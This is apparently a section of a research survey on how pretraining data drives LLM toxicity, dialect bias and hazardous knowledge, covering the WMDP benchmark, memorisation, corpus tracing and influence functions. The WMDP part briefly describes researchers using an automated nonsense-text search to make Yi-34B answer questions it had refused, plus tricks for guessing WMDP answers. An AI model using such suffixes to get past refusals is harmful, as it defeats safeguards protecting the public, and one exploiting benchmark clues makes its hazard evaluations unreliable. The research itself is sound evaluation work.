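When the prompt didn't state a gender, the odds that a character was female were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise a job's share of female characters from 40% to 68%, but from 1% to only 3%, so carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male.

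The prompts may explain some of this shift, since the base model received the start of a first-person account and the later versions received instructions. The written examples don't explain it, because although they contain 7.7% more words for women than for men, most of their mentions of the 15 jobs refer to men.

The base model's stories are also hard to explain with a male-dominated web. Even before post-training, Olmo 3 made the worker a woman more often than US employment figures would predict for nearly all of the 84 jobs in a preliminary test. Its developers had mixed instructions into the last part of general training, and if AI assistants wrote some of that material, it may have reflected their habits. Gender bias can run in a different direction in a recent base model than in the 2019 models.

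Gadhia and colleagues also applied a regard classifier from Sheng and colleagues to stories that did state a gender. The base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. The job made far more difference, with teachers scoring 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics. A model that gives groups different jobs will therefore produce a gap in regard even if it describes everyone in the same job alike.

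### Prejudice against a dialect

All these prompts name a job or a group, and post-training can teach a model to be careful when a group is named. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested prompts in which only a person's way of writing suggests their race. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions in standard English with the same meaning. For example, "they be feelin too real" in one tweet is "they feel too real" in the standard English version. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They also ran the test on unpaired tweets in the two dialects.

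The researchers call the resulting associations covert stereotypes, as distinct from the overt stereotypes that appear when a prompt names African Americans. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The covert stereotypes were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans, including those from a 1933 survey. A general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the effect, which the researchers checked using texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors.

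The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but the experiment isolates the effect of dialect.

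To see what post-training does, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained with human feedback. They rated how favourable each model's strongest associations were, from −2 to 2:

| Average favourability | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback seems to have made the model much more positive about African Americans when prompts named them, but to have left its prejudice against speakers of African American English almost unchanged. The averages come from only nine prompts, so a modest improvement in the covert stereotypes could have gone undetected. Larger models predicted African American English text better but showed more covert prejudice, so familiarity with the dialect does not remove the prejudice.

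The prejudice persists in newer assistants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family rate the same pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The ratings favoured standard English. The gap generally grew when a model saw both tweets in a pair at once, as it might when ranking job applicants, but it did not grow consistently in other versions of Llama.

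Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that explicit mentions of race drew positive answers. The results may differ because post-training made the models cautious about mentions of race but not about the names of dialects.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but did not reliably reduce it when they compared tweets side by side. The three assistants date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

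Hofmann and colleagues argue that models learn this prejudice from web text, which includes parodies of Black speech, and that developers remove open racism from the data but take no comparable steps against contempt for a dialect. They did not test this by changing the data, so the origin of the prejudice is less certain than its existence.

Another possible cause is the scarcity of African American English in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Scarcity would explain why all six models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found a continuation in standard English more probable, even when the preceding text was in African American English. In a multiple-choice version, though, Google's Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time. Scarcity also cannot explain why a model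 associates a dialect with laziness. A model trained on too little of the dialect should be uncertain about its speakers, but the associations Hofmann and colleagues found were specific and matched old American stereotypes. The models therefore probably learned them from text, though not necessarily from text in the dialect.

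## Question tests for hazardous knowledge

Researchers can measure toxicity and bias by scoring the text a model writes, but to test its knowledge they need questions with right answers. A public list of dangerous questions and answers would help attackers, so the early tests by governments and AI companies were mostly private. Each covered only a few scenarios. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public alternative that asks about less dangerous knowledge. A high score is evidence that a model has learned certain facts, but it doesn't show which documents the model learned them from.

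### What WMDP asks

The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants work out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then write questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

| Subject | Questions | Topics, in general terms |
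|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | History of biological weapons, virology, genetic engineering of viruses, access to materials |
| Cyber security | 1,987 | Background knowledge, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, keeping control of a compromised computer |
| Chemistry | 408 | Properties, production, purification and use of dangerous substances |

More than half of the questions are about cyber security, so a single score for the whole test is a poor measure of biology knowledge. Most studies report the subjects separately. About 62% of the cyber security questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing an attack on them, which is often the hardest stage of an attack. Some of these require the model to interpret computer code or network traffic it has never seen. Many of the biology questions, by contrast, are about findings in published papers.

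Li and colleagues' launch announcement in March 2024 gave a total of 4,157 questions, but the version of the test they published at a machine learning conference later that year has 3,668. Scores from the first release are therefore not exactly comparable with later ones.

### Three levels of hazard

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. The middle level includes expert virology and the skill of working out how a program functions without its source code. The highest level covers instructions for making a biological weapon and the ability to attack a power grid.

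WMDP tests only the middle level. Publishing questions from the top level would help attackers, and a model that knows only the bottom level is no more dangerous than a school textbook. The middle level is a useful proxy because it is closely connected to the top. Some of it is precursor knowledge; for example, someone who wanted to design a new virus would first need to understand research on altering existing ones. The rest covers single components of a weapon and topics that border on the most sensitive ones. Li and colleagues also wanted researchers to use the test to develop ways of removing knowledge from models, so they mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety rules, which would be harmful to remove.

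The middle level still contains a lot of ordinary science. For example, 228 of the biology questions are about viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. A model trained to help medical researchers ought to do well on these.

To keep dangerous material out, Li and colleagues asked experts in each field to flag any question they considered sensitive and dropped those questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls on weapons and technology.

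This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight assistant, on both the public and the private questions, before and after applying an unlearning method that they published with the test. Both times, its accuracy on the two sets was similar. If the public questions were a poor proxy, the scores would probably have differed, for example because the model knew the public material but not the sensitive material.

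The check is rather weak, though, and it involved only one model. With only 122 questions, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so it could have missed a moderate gap between the public and private sets. Both sets were also written the same way, so any trick for guessing the public answers would probably work on the private ones. Still, Zephyr-7B apparently got more than half of the withheld questions right, which suggests that some of the knowledge the experts thought too sensitive to publish was in its training text.

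### Scores of the first models

Software scores a model by giving it a question with the four options and reading the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biology | Cyber security | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% |
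| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 49.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 55.3% | 64.7% |

These figures are from the 3,668-question version. In the first release, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on biology and Yi-34B scored 76.3%.

All four models are assistants, but reading the letter probabilities largely bypasses their refusals. Li and colleagues reworded one biology question and one cyber security question so that Yi-34B refused to answer them directly. They then used an automated search to find nonsense text that made the model answer when added to the questions. The model still had the knowledge when it refused, so a test of knowledge has to be separate from a test of what an assistant will tell people.

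Some of each score is luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate g. Its score is then

s = k + (1 − k)·g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

If a model without the relevant knowledge can do no better than chance (g = 25%), Zephyr-7B would know the answers to 52% of the biology questions and GPT-4 to 76%.

Other scores in the same paper cast doubt on that assumption. Li and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, including virology. GPT-4 scored 58.2% on the virology questions and Yi-34B scored 57.2%, both far below their scores on WMDP biology. It would be odd for a model to know expert virology much better than introductory virology, so either the MMLU questions are flawed or ambiguous, or the WMDP questions are easier to answer than their subject matter suggests.

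### What high and low scores mean

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model couldn't help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that it could. A model that knows the answers may refuse to tell the user. Choosing the right answer from four options is also easier than producing it unaided, and an attacker has no such list of options.

A common objection is that lack of knowledge isn't what stops most would-be attackers. They also need practical skill, as well as equipment and materials, which a chatbot can't supply. Li and colleagues reply that these obstacles may shrink as laboratories automate their work and sell it as a service. They also argue that some knowledge helps people get around a shortage of equipment or materials, and that knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if most attempts fail. All of this is plausible, but test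 scores can't settle it. Measuring how much a model helps requires trials in which people attempt tasks with and without it.

A low score is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. WMDP does not change as new threats emerge, and it covers only topics that Li and colleagues chose and could safely publish. It tests knowledge stored in the model, but an assistant that can search the web may need little of that knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, particularly when researchers have altered a model specifically to fail it.

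### Guessing from the answer choices

The most serious known flaw in WMDP is that a test-taker can often find the right answer without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Question writers tend to make the correct answer precise and complete, which also makes it long.

If g is 46% instead of 25%, the estimated share of biology questions that Zephyr-7B knew the answers to falls from 52% to 33%, and GPT-4's share falls from 76% to 67%. Weaker models get more of their score from guessing, so the flaw also makes small models look closer to large ones than they are.

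O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the four options without the question:

| Model | Score without seeing the question |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% |

Llama 3.3 had the best score, and this is probably not due to the test being in its training data. Its developer reports that the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

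All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the total. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 179. So some questions are easy for any capable model to guess. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405, leaving a "robust" subset of 868. Based on their figures, the three models would score between 27% and 34% on this subset without seeing the questions, which is close to chance. Another model might use clues that these three did not.

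They also built a second subset, for which the model never sees the options side by side. Software presents the question alone and calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. A long answer has more tokens, each of which lowers the total probability, so the software corrects for length by choosing the answer a with the highest value of

(1/|a|) · log q(a | question)

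where |a| is the length of the answer and q is the probability that the model gives it. This is called a cloze test. It doesn't work for questions such as those with "both A and C" among the options, and O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find and exclude 197 of them. That left 1,076 questions. The cloze format removes the chance to compare options, but it has a weakness of its own, since a model may know the right answer and still find its particular wording improbable.

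The guessable questions raise scores substantially. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters that scored 52.8% on the full set of biology questions, 73.3% on the 405 guessable questions and 43.2% on the other 868.

However, the 405 questions are still of some use. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a version of the model on a corpus without documents that contained specialist biology terms. This version scored 49.1% on the guessable questions, 24 points lower than the unfiltered version. If clues such as length were enough to answer these questions, removing biology documents should have made little difference. A test-taker who knows biology can often see that an option is false without reading the question, so the three larger models may have been using knowledge as well as clues. The robust subset is a cleaner test than the original, but it probably leaves out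 some questions that do measure knowledge.

A model could also score low because it is unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the ordinary model and a version trained on less strictly filtered data, and trained both on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, after removing those that might teach the relevant biology. Both improved by only about 2 points on the robust subset, and the gap between them remained, so lack of practice explains little of the low scores in this experiment.

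### Saturation and harder tests

WMDP biology no longer distinguishes well between the strongest models. According to *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025), frontier models typically scored between 80% and 90% by early 2025, and GPT-4 had already reached 82% a year earlier. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of models that reason step by step, cites an evaluation of 27 frontier models in which several matched or exceeded experts on WMDP biology. Little room for improvement remains, and some of the questions that strong models still get wrong may be ambiguous or have disputed answers. A low score is still informative for a small model or one trained on filtered data, but leading models are now expected to score high.

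Changing how an old test presents its questions can make it harder. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* paired questions from WMDP biology and two other tests, so that a model had to deal with two at once. Scores fell, and on WMDP they fell further for smaller models. The researchers suggest that pairing may confuse the models, or that having more options makes any question harder. Neither explanation involves knowing less biology, so a WMDP score also depends on how well a model copes with the format.

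Newer tests cover practical work instead of published facts. In the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses. *Reasoning4Sciences* describes it as 322 questions that combine text and images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used the 101 questions that need no image, along with the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with the pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts. Both tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, which also helped develop WMDP.

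These tests are hard for human experts too. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only version of the virology test and 31% on the pathogen test. The 13 models it lists scored between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test, so even the weakest did about one and a half times as well as the experts. Code World Model, a model built for programming, scored about as well as the experts on both tests and no better than other open models. Its developers would have had no reason to train it in virology, so it presumably picked up this knowledge from its general training data.

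Low percentages on such tests do not necessarily mean that the experts know little. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a stricter format, in which each question has between 4 and 10 statements and the test-taker must identify every true one. A random guess succeeds 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten. Partly correct answers get no credit, so a person who judges 77% of individual statements correctly would get only about 21% of six-statement questions right. Scores in this format can't be compared with WMDP scores, where random guessing gives 25%.

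Beating experts on a test is also less impressive than it sounds. In the same study, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. In a real laboratory, they would have more time and could ask colleagues for help. Still, the results show that a model can give better quick advice on some practical problems than a specialist working alone.

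Another test in that study requires long written answers on virology and scores a refusal as zero. This makes sense for measuring how much help users would get. But a cautious assistant could score badly on material it knows well, so a low score is not evidence of ignorance in the way a low WMDP score is.

### Recall and reasoning

If a model's score mostly reflects facts it has read, removing the documents that contain them should remove the ability, but removal will achieve much less if the score mostly reflects reasoning from general science. No study has cleanly separated the two in WMDP scores, though several results give a rough idea of the split.

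Recall probably matters most in biology. Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were likely to be in the models' training data, and they acknowledge that memorised facts may be over-represented. GPT-4 scored 27 points higher on biology than on cyber security, where more questions require working through unfamiliar code. The gap is consistent with recall being easier for the models than reasoning, although the cyber security questions may also be harder or offer fewer clues for guessing.

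The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained allow a more direct estimate. On the robust subset, the ordinary model scored 18.2 points above chance, while the two versions trained on filtered data scored 9.7 and 8.9 points above it. So about half of the ordinary model's score above chance depended on the kind of text that the filters removed. The other half may come from general knowledge of biology, relevant documents that the filters missed, or clues that remain in the questions.

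A model needs facts to reason with, so removing documents also removes some conclusions that the model would have worked out for itself. The lost half and the remaining half therefore don't correspond exactly to recall and reasoning. The estimate also comes from a small model with no training in step-by-step reasoning. A frontier model may be able to derive much more from basic textbooks, so the share that depends on specialist text could be smaller.

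Tests of practical problem-solving should depend less on recall, but some depend on it more than others. ProtocolQA, one of the tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, alters or deletes a step in a published laboratory procedure, describes a hypothetical outcome and asks how to correct the procedure. The altered version appears in no paper, so a model can't simply recall the answer. But a model that has memorised the original procedure could spot the changed step without understanding why it matters.

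The low expert scores on the virology and pathogen tests are more informative. If those experts could search the web, the answers are probably hard to find in any single document. Models that outscore them must then be combining information from many sources or generalising from similar cases. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove a much wider range of biology than the papers behind the WMDP questions.

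Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, since the model cannot have memorised them. The papers behind the biology questions are part of a collection of 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues share with registered users. For a model with an open training corpus, researchers could also check which of these papers the corpus contains, then compare the model's accuracy on questions drawn from those papers with its accuracy on the rest.

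## Tracing what models say back to training documents

Prompting can show that a model writes slurs or answers virology questions, but not which training documents caused this. Researchers try to find those documents by searching the corpus for matching text or by estimating how much each document changed the output. Tracing is easiest when the output copies text from the corpus, but most toxic, biased or hazardous output probably doesn't.

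### Copying, recall and recombination

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes several ways a model can retain training text. In verbatim memorisation, the model reproduces an exact sequence of tokens. In factual memorisation, it states a fact in new words. In stylistic memorisation, it imitates the form of a text but not its content. A model may also combine many sources to produce an answer that none of them contains.

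The phrase "hazardous knowledge regurgitation" mostly refers to recalling facts, and sometimes to combining information from several sources. Strictly, "regurgitation" means verbatim copying, as when a model prints a page of a weapons manual, but the usual tests don't measure that. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP biology as a test of factual knowledge, and tests of laboratory troubleshooting probably require a model to combine sources. Toxic language is closer to stylistic memorisation, since a model can learn to write abusively without storing any particular insult.

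The conditions that lead a model to copy text can differ from those that lead it to recall facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write documents about invented events in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma base models further on web text, with these documents making up 5% of the samples. The models got better at answering questions about the events, but they improved least when trained on structured lists of the facts, even though the lists appeared more often in training than the varied documents did. Removing duplicates from a corpus reduces copying, but it would leave ten differently worded accounts of a dangerous method, and a model may learn the method better from those than from ten copies of one account.

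### How researchers measure memorisation

The standard test gives a model the beginning of a training document and checks whether it reproduces what comes next. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if two conditions hold:

- The training data contains some string p of k tokens, followed directly by s.
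- The model produces exactly s when it is given p and always picks the most likely next token.

They applied this test to the GPT-Neo models, trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. The string to reproduce was always 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable sequences by 19 percentage points. The share also rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies of a sequence in the corpus. Longer prompts extracted more memorized text from the same model. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

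These percentages are far higher than they would be for ordinary training text because the sample deliberately over-represented heavily duplicated passages. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile as a whole.

GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, completed about 6% of the sequences in the same test, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A model can therefore produce 50 tokens that match a document without having learned them from it.

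*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that later studies confirm the effect of size. It also cites research in which models trained on a corpus with duplicates generated ten times as much memorised text as models trained on a deduplicated one. The effect of repetition is less settled. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes between reciting much-copied text, recollecting rare text and reconstructing predictable templates. It found that repetition beyond five copies made little difference to memorisation, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rose steadily up to about 900 copies.

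When nobody is trying to extract training text, how much a model copies depends on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three open base models, including the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and searched each model's training corpus for its outputs. When the prompts were ordinary sentences that didn't appear in the corpus, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. When the prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents, the figure was 14 to 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did when given the start of a training document, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates.

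Exact copying probably explains few of the toxic continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, because the prompts average only 12 tokens and the software draws each next token at random from the likely ones. The setup still somewhat resembles a memorisation test, because the prompts are the beginnings of web sentences that some of the tested models had trained on.

### Facts that appear in few documents

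Counting how often a fact occurs in a corpus is hard because writers can word it in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, since only 33% of the documents in a sample they read contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

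Accuracy still depended strongly on the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and over 55% when about 10,000 were, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. On a similar set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

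Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents were the cause. They trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and another on C4 without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and the two did about equally badly on questions that had few.

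A model of BLOOM's generation would usually fail to recall a rare fact, such as a detail of a laboratory protocol that appears in only three papers, so removing those papers would make little difference. Removing them matters more for a model that can learn the detail from three papers. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well, but this assumes that developers change only the model's size. Developers have since changed the training data too, for example by repeating the best pages up to seven times in Olmo 3, so some rare facts appear more often.

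The frequency of a fact in the training data is also an imperfect predictor of whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model during pretraining and found that it learned some facts that had appeared fewer than ten times and forgot others that had appeared more than a thousand times.

Models can also learn a fact from documents that never state it. *Rewriting History* (2025) removed passages that mention both the subject and the answer from the data between two points in a model's training. The model then learned fewer of the facts it would otherwise have picked up in that period, but its accuracy on them was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would score. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every mention of the people, places or things involved. If models learn hazardous facts the same way, a filter that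 removes only the documents describing a dangerous method will leave some of the knowledge behind.

### Searching the corpus for matching text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for exact matches with a response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The software finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
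2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data. Long matches with unusual words have the smallest products.
3. For each match it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
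5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response.

The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. It is fast because the developers sorted the positions in the corpus in advance by the text that follows each one, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

The method is poorly suited to toxicity. A common insult is short and uses frequent words, so the second step will tend to discard it. If the insult is kept, the user sees only ten of what may be millions of pages containing it. The method also misses facts that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool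 scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The model may have learned the phrase from other pages, or composed it from ordinary grammar, as GPT-2 did with text from The Pile.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same procedure to moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning before them, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, exact matching reveals almost nothing about where a decision came from, and it would probably reveal no more about the source of a prejudice that a model expresses through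 its choices.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if a developer removed one document and retrained the model. It doesn't require the document and the output to share any words.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and training on n documents has set it to the value that minimizes their average loss. At that value, the slopes of the documents' individual losses add up to zero. If we remove a document whose loss has slope a, the remaining slopes add up to −a, so the minimum shifts by about a/(nh), where h is the curvature of the average loss. If the loss on the output we are tracing has slope b, that loss changes by about ab/(nh). When this change is positive, removing the document makes the output less likely, which means the document had contributed to it.

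For a model with many parameters, the same calculation gives the influence of a document z on an output q as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and H is the table of curvatures. The constant 1/n is left out because it doesn't affect the ranking. To trace an output, researchers calculate its slopes, calculate those of each training document, correct for curvature, and rank the documents by the result.

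H has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, it is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is rarely true of neural networks.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on altered data, and compared the real changes with the predictions of four methods.

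| Method | Approach | Correlation with real retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works backwards through every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Approximates training as a few long segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function on the finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed slopes | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly exact, but it needs a record of the training run. Developers of most open-weight models publish only the final parameters, so outsiders can use MAGIC on their own fine-tuning but not on the original pretraining. The methods that researchers can apply to large pretraining corpora have the weakest correlations.

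Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the documents that state a fact. They trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, and kept the facts that the models learned only with those sentences. At most 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one. Those sentences may still have helped the model, since one that often reads about Paris is more likely to give it as an answer. But someone looking for the source of a dangerous fact would mostly find pages that don't contain it.

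When an answer requires reasoning, the influence is spread across even more documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models relied less on any single document when they worked through a problem than when they recalled a fact. Documents that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence answers to others that used the same procedure with different numbers. If planning an experiment works similarly, it may not be possible to trace a model's plan to a small set of documents.

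Most of this work concerns base models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied influence functions to large language models, states that its results show how a base model became able to produce a response. They don't explain why an assistant gave that response rather than another.

### Tracing toxic and hazardous output

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence functions to look for the sources of toxicity. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of OpenWebText and ranked the training examples by their influence on toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts. They then retrained the model without the top-ranked examples. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

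Coalson and colleagues got better results with a simple filter. When they replaced the documents that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25 with clean text, the toxicity probability fell by 46%, from 0.560 to 0.304. Detoxify also scored the results, which biases the comparison in the filter's favor. Still, the standard influence function seems to have been worse at identifying the harmful documents than a classifier that used no information about the model.

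Common words such as "the" scored highly, so Coalson and colleagues subtracted each token's influence on harmless text. They then selected at most 2% of all tokens and trained new models to make those tokens less likely. For a model with a billion parameters, the toxicity probability fell from 0.591 to 0.065. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

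This is a strong result for detoxification but weaker evidence about what caused the toxicity. The new model was trained to avoid the toxic tokens, not just trained without them. When the researchers reversed a direction in its internal activations that seemed to suppress toxicity, every prompt led to at least one toxic continuation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how toxic the model would have been if it had never seen those tokens.

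*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes a way to trace harmful and stereotyped outputs to training documents with less computation, by using the model's internal activations instead of its parameters.

For hazardous knowledge, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on a corpus filtered to exclude specialist biology. They used 130 million tokens, mostly from the documents that accompany WMDP, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved the model's performance on the robust subset of the biology questions. Repeating the fine-tuning without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

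The researchers removed the text and measured the result, which gives direct evidence of cause, but the effect is small. A rise of 0.062 means the probability of the right answer fell by about 6% of its previous value, so much of the useful information was presumably still in the other 90% of tokens. The experiment also traced knowledge to a small fine-tuning set, which is much easier than tracing it to trillions of pretraining tokens.

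Redundancy is a deeper problem for any method that considers documents one at a time. Suppose 1,000 pages contain the same slur and a model can learn it from any 100 of them. Removing one page changes nothing, so each page's influence is zero, and so is the total. Yet removing all 1,000 would prevent the model from learning the slur. Low scores for individual documents are therefore weak evidence that the corpus is harmless, especially for toxicity and bias, which models learn from many interchangeable examples.

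Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

### Word associations and bias

Researchers usually trace bias to word counts across the corpus instead of to particular documents, because bias is a matter of proportions. Thaler and colleagues did this for gender and occupations in OLMo. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to other groups and tracked bias through training.

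They used pairs of sentences that differ in one trait, such as a sentence about Italy being full of lazy people and another about diligent people. For each group word u and trait word v, they calculated the pointwise mutual information

PMI(u, v) = log [p(u, v) / (p(u)·p(v))]

where p(u, v) is how often the words occur together, and p(u) and p(v) are how often each occurs. If they appear together twice as often as chance would predict, the PMI is log 2. Yahia and colleagues subtracted the PMI for the opposite trait from the PMI for the stereotype, and compared the difference with the model's preference between the two sentences.

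OLMo 2 and Pythia tended to prefer the stereotype more strongly on two bias tests where the training corpus was more skewed toward it, after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps, as the models were learning basic language, so post-training can't be its original source.

The correlation still doesn't prove that these word pairs cause the bias. A sentence like "It is a myth that Italians are lazy" raises the count just as an insult does. A stereotype may also affect many other features of a text, and the model could learn from any of them. The correlation also doesn't show that the models amplify the bias in the corpus.

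Comparisons between models trained on different corpora gave mixed results. When developers left Reddit out of one corpus, gender bias moved closer to neutral on both tests, but racial bias rose on one and fell on the other. Scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points among ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, so a difference between two models on one type of bias may be due to chance rather than their data.

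## Attempts to remove toxicity and hazardous knowledge after pretraining

If pretraining has lasting effects on a model, later attempts to remove toxicity and hazardous knowledge should only partly succeed. Researchers have tried many methods, and most reduce harmful output considerably. But a model can stop producing something without losing the ability to produce it, so a drop in measured harmful output is, by itself, weak evidence about what remains in the parameters.

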